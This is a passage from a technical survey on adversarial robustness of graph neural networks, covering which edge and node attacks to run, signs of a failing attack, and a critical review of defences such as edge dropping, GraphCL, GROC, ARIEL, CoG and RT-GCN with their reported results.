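An attacker who can open new accounts but can't edit existing ones needs a node injection attack, such as NIPA, G2A2C or TIRBA, the reinforcement-learning attacks described earlier. Mafi and colleagues list several others that don't learn a policy. TDGIA uses the graph's structure to decide where to attach the new nodes, then optimises their features. HAO makes the new nodes resemble their neighbours so they are harder to spot. WTGIA is for graphs whose nodes contain text. A node injection attack's budget should limit the number of new nodes and the number of edges each can have, and restrict their features to values that a real node could have.

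### Which attack to run

The same edge attacks can be used for graph classification, with the loss computed for each graph instead of each node. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) uses PGD, PR-BCD and GR-BCD, and its datasets include sets of graphs to classify. Pooling can make gradients uninformative, so it's safer to also run a search that only queries the model. For a single edge flip on a small graph, trying every possible flip is better than either method.

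| Task | Attacker's access | Graph size | Suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node, edges | Full | Any on which the network itself can run | Local PR-BCD |
| One node, edges or words | Data and labels, but not the model | A few thousand nodes | Nettack |
| All test nodes, edges | Full | Up to about 20,000 nodes | PGD with tanh margin, and a greedy attack with masked cross-entropy |
| All test nodes, edges | Full | More than 20,000 nodes | PR-BCD, or GR-BCD if the budget exceeds the block |
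| All test nodes, edges changed before training | Data and labels | A few thousand nodes | Metattack |
| All test nodes, edges changed before training | Data and labels | Larger | PR-BCD with a substitute and few training steps |
| Whole graphs, edges | Full | Tens of nodes | Every single flip, then PGD for larger budgets |
| Whole graphs, edges | Confidence scores | Tens or hundreds of nodes | Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search |
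| Continuous features | Full | Any on which the network itself can run | PGD with 40 or more steps and several restarts |
| Binary features of one node | Full | Any on which the network itself can run | Greedy word flips, scored as in Nettack or SepAttack |
| New nodes only | Confidence scores | A few thousand nodes | TIRBA or G2A2C |

### Signs that the attack is failing

High accuracy under attack can mean that the defence works or that the attack has broken down. Several patterns point to a broken attack:

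- The attack loss rises but accuracy doesn't fall. Geisler and colleagues saw this with cross-entropy. In some runs accuracy dropped at first and then recovered almost completely while the loss kept rising. Try the tanh margin.
- Accuracy swings up and down from one step to the next. The loss may be ignoring nodes as soon as they are misclassified, so that PGD's projection undoes the flips.
- The fractional graph fools the network but the sampled graph doesn't. The attack has found a weakness that whole flips can't exploit. Draw more samples or try a greedy attack.
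- More rounds or a larger block make PR-BCD noticeably stronger. The search hadn't finished, so keep increasing them until the result stops changing.
- Results vary widely between restarts. On two of the web-page networks, the standard deviation of PGD's error rate across five runs was between 10 and 22 points. Run several restarts for each network and keep the most harmful.
- The gradients are zero or undefined. This can happen when a defence deletes edges by a fixed rule before the network sees the graph. The attacker then needs a smooth approximation of that rule or a search that doesn't use gradients.
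- A larger budget does less damage, or random flips do as much as the optimised ones.
- Accuracy stays high even when the attacker can replace all of a node's edges. Check whether the network uses the edges at all, and whether the program is passing it the changed graph.

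## Training on randomly augmented graphs, and GraphCL's test against the 2018 attacks

The defence against edge attacks that takes the least computation is to delete random edges during training, so that the network learns not to rely on any particular one. Dai and colleagues tried this in their 2018 paper, and it made their GCN only slightly harder to mislead. GraphCL, a pre-training method from 2020, uses more kinds of random change and trains the network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same graph. Its developers reported much larger gains against three of the four 2018 attacks, but gaps in their test make those gains hard to interpret.

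### Dropping edges at each training step

Each training step with edge dropping deletes a random set of edges from the whole graph and updates the network's weights on the graph that remains. The deleted edges are then restored, and a new set is drawn for the next step. Dropout, a common technique, instead sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero and leaves the graph unchanged.

Dai and colleagues call this adversarial training, although it doesn't involve an attack. They also expected training on attacked graphs to help, because a fixed number of nodes allows only a finite number of graphs. But even 20 nodes allow 2¹⁹⁰ graphs, or about 10⁵⁷, which is too many for any training set to cover. They chose random dropping because it adds almost no computation.

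The table compares normal training to training with edge dropping on the four networks from their node classification tests. As before, the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of each target. In each cell, the first number is for normal training and the second is for edge dropping.

| | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack (%) | 71.60 → 71.30 | 81.00 → 81.70 | 79.90 → 79.50 | 88.67 → 88.55 |
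| Points lost to RandSampling | 4.00 → 3.60 | 2.50 → 2.50 | 0.90 → 1.30 | 1.23 → 1.11 |
| Points lost to GradArgmax | 8.60 → 7.40 | 9.70 → 9.20 | 7.50 → 7.10 | 2.34 → 1.23 |
| Points lost to GeneticAlg | 7.90 → 6.70 | 9.80 → 9.10 | 7.60 → 7.00 | 2.71 → 2.10 |
| Points lost to RL-S2V | 8.90 → 7.40 | 9.80 → 8.90 | 7.10 → 6.60 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

On Cora, accuracy under RL-S2V rose from 71.20% to 72.80%, but accuracy without an attack also rose by 0.7 points, so the attack did only 0.9 points less damage. On Pubmed, accuracy under RL-S2V rose only from 72.80% to 72.90%, but accuracy without an attack fell by 0.4 points, so the attack did 0.5 points less damage. It's best to report both accuracy under attack and the drop the attack causes, because the first is what a user of the model would experience, while the change in the second measures how much the defence altered the attack's effect.

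Dai and colleagues put the improvement from edge dropping at about one percentage point. For the three attacks that search for a harmful edge, it ranges from 0.4 to 1.5 points and averages 0.8, or about eight targets in a thousand. They report one figure per setting, so a different training run might have changed any one of these results. But all 12 comparisons favour edge dropping, which suggests a small real effect.

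The largest relative improvement is on Finance, where edge dropping roughly halved the damage from GradArgmax. It weakened RL-S2V, which doesn't use gradients, much less. This may be because edge dropping made the gradient less useful for finding harmful deletions without making many of them harmless. Exhaustive search would have settled this, but Dai and colleagues don't report it for the defended networks.

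These conditions favour the defence, because the attacker makes the same kind of change that the network was trained on. The paper doesn't give the share of edges dropped during training. If it was 20%, a node with four links would lose exactly one of them in about 41% of the training steps. The gain may be small partly because there are so few labels. The GCN trains on only 140 labelled papers on Cora, so it learns to handle missing links mainly around those papers. Some harmful deletions also remove real evidence about a paper's topic, which no training method can restore.

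### How GraphCL works

You, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations*, designed GraphCL mainly for tasks with few labels, and robustness was a secondary claim. Labelling a molecule can take laboratory work, so they wanted a network to learn as much as possible from unlabelled graphs first. GraphCL alters graphs in four ways, each assuming something about what determines the label.

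| Augmentation | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Node dropping | Removes random nodes and their edges | The label survives the loss of some nodes |
| Edge perturbation | Adds and removes random edges | The label doesn't depend on exact connections |
| Attribute masking | Hides the features of random nodes | The remaining features are enough |
| Subgraph sampling | Keeps one connected part of the graph | A part reveals the label of the whole |

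The default ratio is 0.2 for all four, but it doesn't mean the same thing each time. Node dropping removes a fifth of the nodes. Subgraph sampling starts from a random node and keeps adding neighbours, and the algorithm in You and colleagues' appendix stops when it has slightly more than a fifth of the nodes. It therefore discards nearly 80% of the graph. (Taken literally, the algorithm never stops if it starts in a separate piece that has too few nodes.)

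Pre-training and fine-tuning go as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled graphs. For each one, choose two augmentations at random from the permitted set and apply them separately to get two views.
2. Run the same GNN, called the encoder, on both views to get one vector for each.
3. Pass each vector through a projection head, a small two-layer network.
4. Compute a contrastive loss, which is low when the two views of a graph have similar vectors and views of different graphs have dissimilar ones.
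5. Update the encoder and the projection head to reduce the loss, then repeat with the next batch.
6. Discard the projection head, attach a classifier to the encoder and fine-tune on labelled graphs.

The loss for one graph is

ℓ = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two views of the graph, and each s⁻ is the similarity between a view of this graph and a view of another graph in the batch. The sum runs over those other graphs. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

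Suppose a batch has three graphs and τ is 0.5. The two views of the first graph have a similarity of 0.9, and its similarities to the other two graphs are 0.1 and 0. The numerator is exp(1.8), or 6.05, and the denominator is exp(0.2) + exp(0), or 2.22. The loss is −log(6.05/2.22), or about −1.00. If an augmentation damages the graph so much that the similarity of its two views falls to 0.2, the numerator falls to 1.49 and the loss rises to 0.40.

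Negative losses are normal with this formula because the denominator leaves out the matching pair. They can look like a bug, and *PyTorch implementation for Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020), the official code release, links to a user's report of a negative loss. SimCLR, the image method that GraphCL adapts, includes the matching pair in the denominator. With that version, the two losses in the example would be 0.31 and 0.91, and the loss could never fall below zero. Loss curves from two implementations are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same version.

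The method doesn't use labels during pre-training, so it also pushes apart the representations of graphs that belong to the same class, and fine-tuning has to bring them back together.

### Why random changes may not prepare a network for chosen ones

GraphCL could plausibly help against attacks. An encoder that has to produce nearly the same vector after a fifth of the edges change can't base that vector on any single edge, and a one-edge attack changes the graph much less than the augmentations used in training.

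Pre-training minimises the average loss over random changes, while an attacker looks for the worst change. Suppose that none of the 190 possible flips in a 20-node graph changes its true label, and that only two make the network misclassify it. A random flip causes an error about 1% of the time, but an attacker who tries every flip always succeeds. Further training on random flips would provide only a weak signal for correcting those two errors.

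Random changes also rarely include the particular edge an attacker would add. *AutoGCL* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes edge perturbation as removing a share of the edges and then adding the same number at random. For a 20-node graph with 25 edges and a ratio of 0.2, this adds five edges, so any given missing edge has about a 3% chance of appearing in a view, and the network will encounter most of the possible additions during training. On Cora, the same ratio adds about 1,056 edges among 3.7 million missing pairs, so a given missing edge appears about once in 3,500 views. Random training therefore prepares a network better for attacks on small graphs than on large ones.

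The network may also lose the invariance it does learn. The contrastive loss applies to the output of the projection head, which is removed before the classifier is used, and the encoder's own vectors can vary more than that output when the graph changes. Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder's weights to fit the labels, without requiring its vectors to stay stable under such changes.

### GraphCL's results against the 2018 attacks

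To test robustness, You and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' component-counting task, with structure2vec as the encoder. The table gives the percentage of graphs classified correctly with and without GraphCL pre-training. Each layer is one round of structure2vec updates.

| Layers | Pre-training | No attack | RandSampling | GradArgmax | RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 93.20 | 78.73 | 69.47 | 42.93 |
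| 2 | GraphCL | 94.73 | 80.68 | 69.26 | 42.20 |
| 3 | None | 98.20 | 92.27 | 64.60 | 41.93 |
| 3 | GraphCL | 98.33 | 92.60 | 89.33 | 61.66 |
| 4 | None | 98.87 | 95.13 | 95.80 | 70.20 |
| 4 | GraphCL | 99.00 | 97.40 | 97.00 | 84.86 |

GraphCL raised accuracy under RL-S2V by 19.7 points for the three-layer network and 14.7 points for the four-layer network, with almost no change in accuracy before the attack. RL-S2V still reversed 37% of the three-layer network's correct predictions, down from 57%, and 14% of the four-layer network's, down from 29%. GraphCL didn't help the two-layer network. Its accuracy under RL-S2V was 0.7 points lower with GraphCL, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,500 test graphs.

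The 24.7-point gain against GradArgmax with three layers is the largest in the table and probably the least informative. Without any defence, adding a fourth layer raised accuracy under GradArgmax by 31 points, so the attack's success depends heavily on the network. Against the pre-trained three-layer network, GradArgmax did only slightly more damage than one random change, while RL-S2V left accuracy nearly 28 points lower than GradArgmax did. Accuracy therefore stayed at 89.33% under GradArgmax because the attack failed to find harmful edges that RL-S2V could find.

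Xia, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *SimGRACE*, concluded that GraphCL performs well against random attacks but unsatisfactorily against adversarial ones. This fits the accuracies, which are at least 80% under RandSampling and as low as 42% under RL-S2V. But GraphCL's largest gain was 19.7 points under RL-S2V, compared with 2.3 under RandSampling, where there was less room to improve. Xia and colleagues also note that the GraphCL paper doesn't explain why its pre-training should improve robustness.

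### Why two layers left no room for improvement

The design of structure2vec explains the two-layer result. Every node in this task has the same feature, so every node has the same vector after the first round. In the second round, each node adds up its neighbours' vectors, so its new vector depends only on how many neighbours it has. The network then sums the node vectors, so a two-layer network's answer can depend only on the list of degrees, whatever its weights.

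The five-node graph from earlier is a chain of three nodes beside a pair. Joining the ends of the chain leaves two pieces, a triangle and a pair. Joining one end of the chain to one end of the pair makes one piece, a chain of five nodes. In both graphs, three nodes have two neighbours and two nodes have one. A two-layer network has to give both graphs the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

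An attacker who may add edges inside a piece can exploit this, and no pre-training can prevent it. A third layer lets each node's output depend on its neighbours' degrees, which is enough to tell these two graphs apart. This explains why pre-training could help only with three or four layers, though it doesn't prove that pre-training caused the gains there. It's also a reason to check whether an architecture can represent a robust answer before trying to train it to produce one.

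### What the test leaves open

The figures for networks without pre-training exactly match the 2018 results for graphs of 15–20 nodes, including those for RandSampling. A fresh run of a random attack would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers, so You and colleagues probably copied these figures from the earlier paper. The two sets of networks may therefore differ in training code, settings and total training time as well as in pre-training. A fair baseline would use the same code and the same number of training steps without the contrastive stage.

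Another useful control would be to train on augmented graphs without the contrastive loss. Yuning You and colleagues did this in their accuracy experiments, which used a GCN and labels for 10% of the graphs. On PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, accuracy was 70.4% with ordinary training, 70.3% with augmentation alone and 74.2% with GraphCL. On GITHUB, a set of social networks, it was 60.9% with either ordinary training or augmentation alone, and 65.8% with GraphCL. Most of the benefit on these two datasets came from the contrastive stage, but there are no such figures for robustness.

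The choice of attacks and graphs also favours the defence. The test omits GeneticAlg, which was the strongest of the four attacks in all 12 of the original settings. It also omits five-layer networks and graphs of 40–50 and 90–100 nodes. The larger graphs would have been a harder test, because extra layers had given undefended networks little or no protection on them.

Each of the table's 12 figures for GraphCL is probably the result of one training run. Eleven of them correspond to a whole number of correct graphs out of 1,500, with a few truncated instead of rounded, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several runs. Gains of 15 to 20 points are far larger than the sampling error, but the table gives no measure of how much they would vary between runs.

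How to interpret the gain also depends on which network RL-S2V trained against. If You and colleagues trained it on the undefended network and reused it on the defended one, they ran a transfer attack, and part of the gain could come from the attacker having learned to exploit the undefended network's mistakes. The paper and its appendix say only that the attacks follow the default settings of Dai and colleagues. The two-layer result is weak evidence against a reused attacker, which would probably have lost some strength there too. But two-layer networks can share the same weaknesses, so a reused attack might work on both the defended and undefended versions. The code release has a separate component for this experiment, which anyone repeating the test should check to see how the attacker was trained and which augmentations the defence used.

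In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020), four reviewers asked about novelty, theory and node-level tasks, but none questioned the design of the robustness test. One listed greater robustness among the paper's findings.

With a budget of one edge, a much better and simpler test for this task is to try every flip that preserves the number of pieces. A graph of 15–20 nodes has between 105 and 190 possible flips, so this means running the network on at most 285,000 graphs, which is quick for a network this small. The result would be exact and wouldn't depend on how RL-S2V was trained. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* warns that random noise and transfer attacks can overestimate robustness, so for larger budgets an attack has to take the defence into account.

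### When a random change alters the label

Component counting is an odd task for testing GraphCL, because three of its four augmentations can change the right answer. The five-node graph shows how often:

| Change to the five-node graph | Possible changes | Changes that alter the number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one edge | 3 | 3 |
| Add one edge | 7 | 6 |
| Drop one node | 5 | 1 |
| Mask one node's feature | 5 | 0 |

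Edge deletions would do less damage in larger graphs with more rings, since removing an edge from a ring doesn't disconnect it. Subgraph sampling is the worst choice for this task because it always returns one connected piece, so a view of a three-piece graph looks like a one-piece graph. An encoder that treats the two as equivalent has learned to ignore the number of pieces, which is what it needs to count. Attribute masking is safe, but it has little effect when every node has the same feature.

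Accuracy before the attack didn't fall, which may be because Dai and colleagues' split leaves 13,350 labelled graphs for training, and fine-tuning on that many could make up for poor pre-training. If the augmentations changed the labels, the extra robustness may have come from longer training or better starting weights, not from learning to ignore harmless changes. Comparing models pre-trained with only attribute masking to models pre-trained with only subgraph sampling would help to separate these explanations.

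The same problem arises with molecules. Xia et al. give the example of a phenyl ring, a ring of six carbon atoms found in many drugs. Dropping one carbon breaks the ring and leaves a chain with very different chemical properties. In experiments by You et al., edge perturbation reduced accuracy on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, at every strength they tried, probably because changing a single bond can produce a different compound or an impossible one.

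Social networks tolerate edge perturbation better than molecules do. It raised accuracy on COLLAB and on a set of Reddit discussion networks, and stronger perturbation helped more on COLLAB. Attribute masking raised accuracy by 5.1 points on COLLAB, which has dense graphs, but by only 0.2 points on the sparse Reddit networks. This is probably because the features of a node's many neighbours can make up for its missing ones. You and colleagues chose node dropping and subgraph sampling for molecules, all four augmentations for dense social networks, and all but attribute masking for sparse ones. Component graphs don't fit into any of these groups.

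Yin and colleagues repeated part of this comparison and got a different result for subgraph sampling. They pre-trained with each augmentation separately and then used labels for 10% of the graphs. DD, like PROTEINS, is a set of protein graphs.

| Accuracy (%) | NCI1 | PROTEINS | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 72.99 | 67.50 | 72.91 |
| Node dropping | 72.55 | 71.98 | 76.66 |
| Edge perturbation | 71.85 | 70.72 | 73.34 |
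| Subgraph sampling | 72.70 | 62.99 | 68.33 |
| Attribute masking | 72.87 | 70.72 | 74.96 |
| Two of the four, chosen at random | 72.94 | 71.08 | 75.29 |

Subgraph sampling lowered accuracy by more than four points on both protein datasets, although You and colleagues had found it generally beneficial. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 7.8 points, so the disagreement may be partly noise. The sampling ratio could also matter, since keeping a fifth of a protein may discard the part that determines its class. Node dropping was the best single augmentation on both protein datasets, and none of the augmentations helped on NCI1. In a separate test on NCI1, raising the edge perturbation ratio from 0 to 0.4 steadily reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 70.3%, which agrees with the earlier finding.

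Much of this evidence comes from graph classification with other GNNs. The appendix to the GraphCL paper also tests node classification with a GCN. On PATTERN, a set of artificial graphs, the GCN reached 70.5% without pre-training, and pre-training with each of the four augmentations lowered this by between 1.9 and 2.7 points. Some other GNNs improved in the same experiment, so an augmentation that helps one architecture may not help a GCN, even without an attack.

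Several later methods try to avoid label changes by choosing the alterations more carefully. Yin and colleagues' AutoGCL trains a separate network to decide whether to keep, drop or mask each node. With the labels hidden during pre-training, it reached 82.0% on NCI1, compared with 77.9% for GraphCL, but it did slightly worse on COLLAB. *GCL-ALG* also replaces fixed augmentations with learned ones. SimGRACE leaves the graph unchanged and adds random noise to a copy of the encoder's weights, so the two vectors it compares come from the same graph. This can't change the label, but the network never trains on a graph with altered edges.

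### Dropping edges compared with adding them

An augmentation for node classification has to leave each node's neighbourhood informative. Most contrastive methods drop edges and few add them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Dropping Edges Usually Outperform Adding Edges in Graph Contrastive Learning?*, offer an explanation based on what they call the error passing rate. This is the share of the total edge weight in a GCN that belongs to edges between nodes of different classes:

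r = (sum of Âᵢⱼ over edges between classes) / (sum of Âᵢⱼ over all edges)

A low rate means that a node receives most of its input from its own class. To work out how one edge changes the rate, Xu, Huang and colleagues assume that every node receives the same share k of its input from other classes. Adding an edge between classes then raises the rate by an amount proportional to 1 − k, and adding one within a class lowers it by an amount proportional to k. Deleting an edge has the opposite effect.

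If k is 0.2, wrongly adding an edge between classes does 0.8 units of harm, while wrongly deleting a useful edge does 0.2. Xu, Huang and colleagues argue that dropping edges is more stable for this reason, since k is below 0.5 in most graphs.

The difference is even greater if we consider which edges a random change is likely to pick. Suppose a graph has seven classes of equal size. About six out of seven missing edges would join different classes, so a random addition raises the rate by about 0.66 units on average. A random deletion doesn't change the rate on average, because it removes good and bad edges in proportion to how common they are. Dropping random edges leaves a node with less information, but the mix of classes around it stays about the same.

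The analysis depends on strong assumptions. In a real network, nodes near the boundary between two classes receive far more input from the other class than nodes in the middle of their own. One theorem also requires the highest degree in the graph to be less than four times the lowest, so if any node has a single neighbour, no node can have more than three. This excludes Cora. The experiments are better evidence for the practical conclusion. On CiteSeer and WikiCS, a network of linked Wikipedia articles, dropping edges gave higher accuracy than adding them, with all other settings fixed.

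Adding edges can still be useful if the program chooses them carefully. An edge's effect is proportional to 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), so an edge between two nodes of degree 16 changes the rate only a quarter as much as one between two nodes of degree 4. Xu, Huang and colleagues' method, EPAGCL, favours additions and deletions between well-connected nodes, and adds edges to only one of the two views. A GCN trained this way reached 86.1% on Cora, against 85.3% for GRACE, a similar method that drops edges and masks features at random. In a separate comparison without feature masking, EPAGCL beat dropping alone on every dataset tested, and dropping alone outperformed adding alone.

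All of these results are for accuracy on clean graphs, where the changes that work best are the least like an attack. EPAGCL picks edges that will do little harm if they are wrong, so it avoids the most harmful ones, which an attacker would choose. Attackers can also add edges, and a network trained only on graphs with edges removed has not been trained on nodes with new neighbours. Jovanović, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, therefore used views that insert edges as well as remove them, and chose some of the changes adversarially.

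## Building views of the graph that are meant to resist attack

Random augmentation rarely produces the changes an attacker would choose, so researchers have tried two other approaches. One trains the network on views chosen adversarially to contain harmful changes. The other adds a view that an edge attack can't alter, usually a graph built from the nodes' features. The published gains are often large, but almost all were measured against attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Under the heaviest attacks on Cora, some of these defences do only slightly better than a network that ignores the citation links.

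### Choosing harmful views by gradient

GROC, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, picks edges by gradient, much as GradArgmax does. But it tries to raise the contrastive loss, so it needs no labels. Each training step works on a batch of 10 nodes, called anchors:

1. Hide random features to make two views of the graph.
2. List the edges near the anchors as candidates for deletion. As candidates for addition, list the missing edges between an anchor and any node that is within reach of another anchor but not of this one.
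3. Temporarily put all the candidate additions into both views with a tiny weight, and compute the gradient of the contrastive loss for every candidate.
4. In each view, make the deletions and additions that should raise the loss most.
5. Train the encoder to give each anchor similar vectors in the two views.

Restricting additions to the anchors keeps the list short. On Cora it has at most about 27,000 entries, instead of 3.7 million.

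Jovanović and colleagues then attacked 40 nodes in each dataset with Nettack. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora. The "no attack" column covers all 1,000 test papers, and the others cover only the 40 targets.

| Training | No attack | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with labels | 81.5 | 66.0 | 39.5 | 26.0 |
| GRACE, random deletions | 81.6 | 63.0 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
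| GRACE, deletions chosen by gradient | 82.4 | 65.5 | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| GROC | 77.0 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 |

With five changes per target, choosing the deletions by gradient gained 4 points over GRACE, while GROC gained 14. GROC's edge additions probably account for most of the difference, since Nettack relies heavily on adding edges. But GROC also trains in much smaller batches, which changes which nodes the loss pushes apart, and no experiment separates the two effects.

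GROC lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy on Cora compared with GRACE, and training took about ten times as long. Cora was also the dataset where GROC did best. On the other four datasets, its gain over GRACE with five changes ranged from −0.5 to 3.5 points.

Nettack computed its changes using a separate GCN, so the test measured robustness to a transfer attack rather than an adaptive one. An attack computed against GROC's own encoder might have done more damage. The set-up was also transductive, and in that setting a model can score well by memorising the clean graph.

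*ARIEL* (Feng, Jing and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of a 2022 paper, keeps GRACE's two random views and adds a third, built with PGD to be as hard as possible to match with the first. In five steps, PGD can change up to 10% of the edges and shift each feature by up to 0.5. ARIEL does this on random samples of 500 or 3,000 nodes, so a training step on the largest graph took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.88 for GRACE.

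Views this hard can make training collapse. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that people often buy together, the encoder sometimes learned nothing. ARIEL therefore adds a penalty for each node:

max(0, 2s₁₂ − s₁ − s₂)

Here s₁₂ is the similarity between the node's vectors in the two random views, and s₁ and s₂ are the similarities of those two vectors to the node's vector in the original graph. The program makes each view independently from the original, so the views shouldn't resemble each other more than they resemble the original. If s₁₂ is 0.9 while s₁ and s₂ are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.3.

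To test robustness, Feng and colleagues hid 20% of the features at random and then used Metattack to change 20% of the edges before training. On CiteSeer, ARIEL reached 69.1%, compared with 63.2% for GRACE and 63.0% for a GCN. On Cora it reached 80.3%, but an undefended GCN reached 80.0%.

The attack seems to have been weak on Cora, where it lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 4 points. Metattack with the same budget lowered it by 24 points in the tests of CoG described below, so the Cora result is poor evidence for or against ARIEL. This test wasn't adaptive either. ARIEL also has a more basic difficulty with poisoning. It makes its views from a graph that already contains the attacker's edges, and most of those edges survive in every view, so training the views to agree does little to expose them.

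### Adversarial training with labels

Ordinary adversarial training uses the classification loss instead of the contrastive one. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [max over Ã of loss(f(Ã; θ), y)]

where Ã is any graph within the budget and y holds the true labels. At each step, the program attacks the current network and then updates the weights to classify the attacked graph correctly.

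The contrastive version can learn from every node, which matters when few nodes have labels. But the defence has to prevent misclassification, and an attack that doesn't use labels can shift a node's vector a long way without causing any.

The choice of network also affects robustness. Because a GCN weights neighbours by degree, training can reduce their overall influence relative to the node itself only by changing W. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which exposed the memorisation problem, Gosch and colleagues improved robustness to edge changes by using GNNs that learn how to spread information over the graph. Such a network can learn to give distant or unreliable neighbours less weight.

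Adversarial training can also overfit, so that the network resists attacks on its training nodes but not on new ones. In 2025, Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived an upper limit on the gap between the two losses. For edge attacks on a GCN with degree weights, the limit is proportional to

(ηKC)ᵀ × [2αε/(d + 1) + KC/n]

The network has K layers and trains for T steps of size η on n labelled nodes. The attacker can change at most ε edges at any one node, and d is the lowest degree in the graph. The constants α and C depend on the loss and the network, and C grows exponentially with K.

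More labels shrink only the second term in the brackets, so the formula gives no reason to expect that labels alone will close the gap. The degree weights reduce the first term only if every node has several neighbours. In a graph like Cora, where some papers have only one, 2/(d + 1) is 1 and the weights don't reduce the term. Because T is an exponent, the limit becomes enormous over hundreds of training steps unless ηKC is below 1, so the formula shows what widens the gap but doesn't predict its size.

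### A graph built from features alone

An attacker who can change only edges can't affect a graph that the defender builds from the features. The usual choice is a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which links each node to the k nodes with the most similar features. The measure is normally cosine similarity, as in GraphCL's loss. For papers described by the words they contain, this is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts.

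Take four papers, two on computing and two on biology:

| Paper | Words | Most similar paper | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | neural, network, layer | q | 0.82 |
| q | neural, network | p | 0.82 |
| r | gene, protein, cell | s | 0.67 |
| s | network, gene, protein | r | 0.67 |

The genuine citations are p–q and r–s, and an attacker adds a false one, p–r. With k = 1, the feature graph contains p–q and r–s but not p–r, because p and r have no words in common. Adding or deleting citations would not change the feature graph.

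Each paper's score is its number of computing words minus its number of biology words, which gives 3 for p, 2 for q, −3 for r and −1 for s. From these scores, a one-layer GCN with a weight of 1 gives p an output of 2.5 on the clean citation graph. The false citation reduces this to 0.82, but the output on the feature graph stays at 2.5. A defence that averages the two views gets 1.66, which recovers about half of the loss.

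Using the feature graph lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In tests of CoG, a defence from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), a GCN correctly classified 71.1% of the papers in Cora using a feature graph with k = 50, compared with 83.5% using the citations. Edge attacks cannot lower the 71.1%, so it is a useful baseline. If a more elaborate defence falls below it, the defender would do better to discard the citations and use the feature graph.

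### Combining a feature graph with the attacked graph

GNAT, which Li, Di and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, starts from the observation that attackers mostly add edges between nodes of different classes. It tries to outweigh these edges by adding others that probably join nodes of the same class, in three separate graphs:

- The topology graph links each node to every node within a set distance, such as two steps.
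- The feature graph links each node to its most similar nodes, typically 5 to 20 of them.
- The ego graph keeps the existing edges but adds extra self-loops. With 10 of them, a node's own features count for roughly 10 times as much as a neighbour's.

One GCN processes all three graphs with the same weights, and GNAT averages the three outputs. Training GNAT on Cora took about 1 second, compared with 0.6 seconds for a plain GCN and 22 minutes for Pro-GNN, a defence that learns a cleaner graph as it trains.

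CoG (short for "co-training on graph") uses separate models for the two kinds of information. One is usually a GCN on the citation graph. The other uses only features, either through a feature graph or with no graph at all. They train each other as follows:

1. Train both models on the labelled nodes.
2. Adjust each model's confidence scores so that they match how often it is right on validation data.
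3. Let each model label the unlabelled nodes it is most confident about, 250 per round in the main tests, while keeping the classes in their original proportions. If both pick the same node, use the more confident label.
4. Add these nodes to the training set and repeat.
5. Average the two models' predictions.

The two models in a combined defence have to depend on different data, not just differ in design. Wu, Wu and colleagues also combined a GCN with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Metattack still succeeded against the pair because both models relied on the same edges.

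Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, were concerned that existing defences protect nodes with few neighbours less well than others. Their method, De2GNN, first deletes edges between nodes with little in common, as the older defence Jaccard-GCN does. It then trains a temporary GNN on the cleaned graph. If this GNN classifies a node with five or fewer edges with high confidence, De2GNN links that node to others that the GNN puts in the same class with high confidence. Finally, one GCN runs on this repaired graph and another on a feature graph, and an attention layer combines their outputs using separate weights for each node.

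### Filtering several random views together

RT-GCN, from Wu, Shu and colleagues in *Robust Tensor Graph Convolutional Networks via T-SVD based Graph Augmentation*, uses community structure rather than feature similarity. It assumes that real graphs consist of communities whose members have similar sets of neighbours. If all the members of a community had the same neighbours, their rows in the adjacency matrix would be identical, and the matrix would have low rank, meaning that a few row patterns would describe all of it. False edges between communities tend to break these patterns, so discarding the weaker patterns should remove many of the false edges.

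RT-GCN makes four copies of the graph with random edges added and dropped, and stacks them with the original into a tensor, a three-dimensional table. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the stack, then applies a GCN designed for tensors. In each layer, every output view combines the edges of all five views with their features. For the first view, before the weights and activation, this gives

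C₁ = A₁X₁ + A₅X₂ + A₄X₃ + A₃X₄ + A₂X₅

where Aᵢ and Xᵢ are the normalised adjacency matrix and the features of view i. But the augmentation changes only the edges, so all the feature tables are the same, and the sum becomes (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)X. The other four output views come out identical, and the same thing happens in the next layer. By the published formulas, then, the tensor network is equivalent to an ordinary GCN on the sum of the five filtered graphs, which would be much simpler to program and to attack.

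### How much the extra views add

The table gives the percentage accuracy of all four defences under Metattack on the same version of Cora, with labels for 10% of the papers.

| Defence | Edges changed | GCN, attacked | Defence, attacked | Defence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNAT | 10% | 72.8 | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| CoG (GCN and feature graph) | 20% | 59.6 | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| De2GNN | 25% | 45.7 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
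| RT-GCN | 25% | 50.1 | 72.3 | 85.3 |

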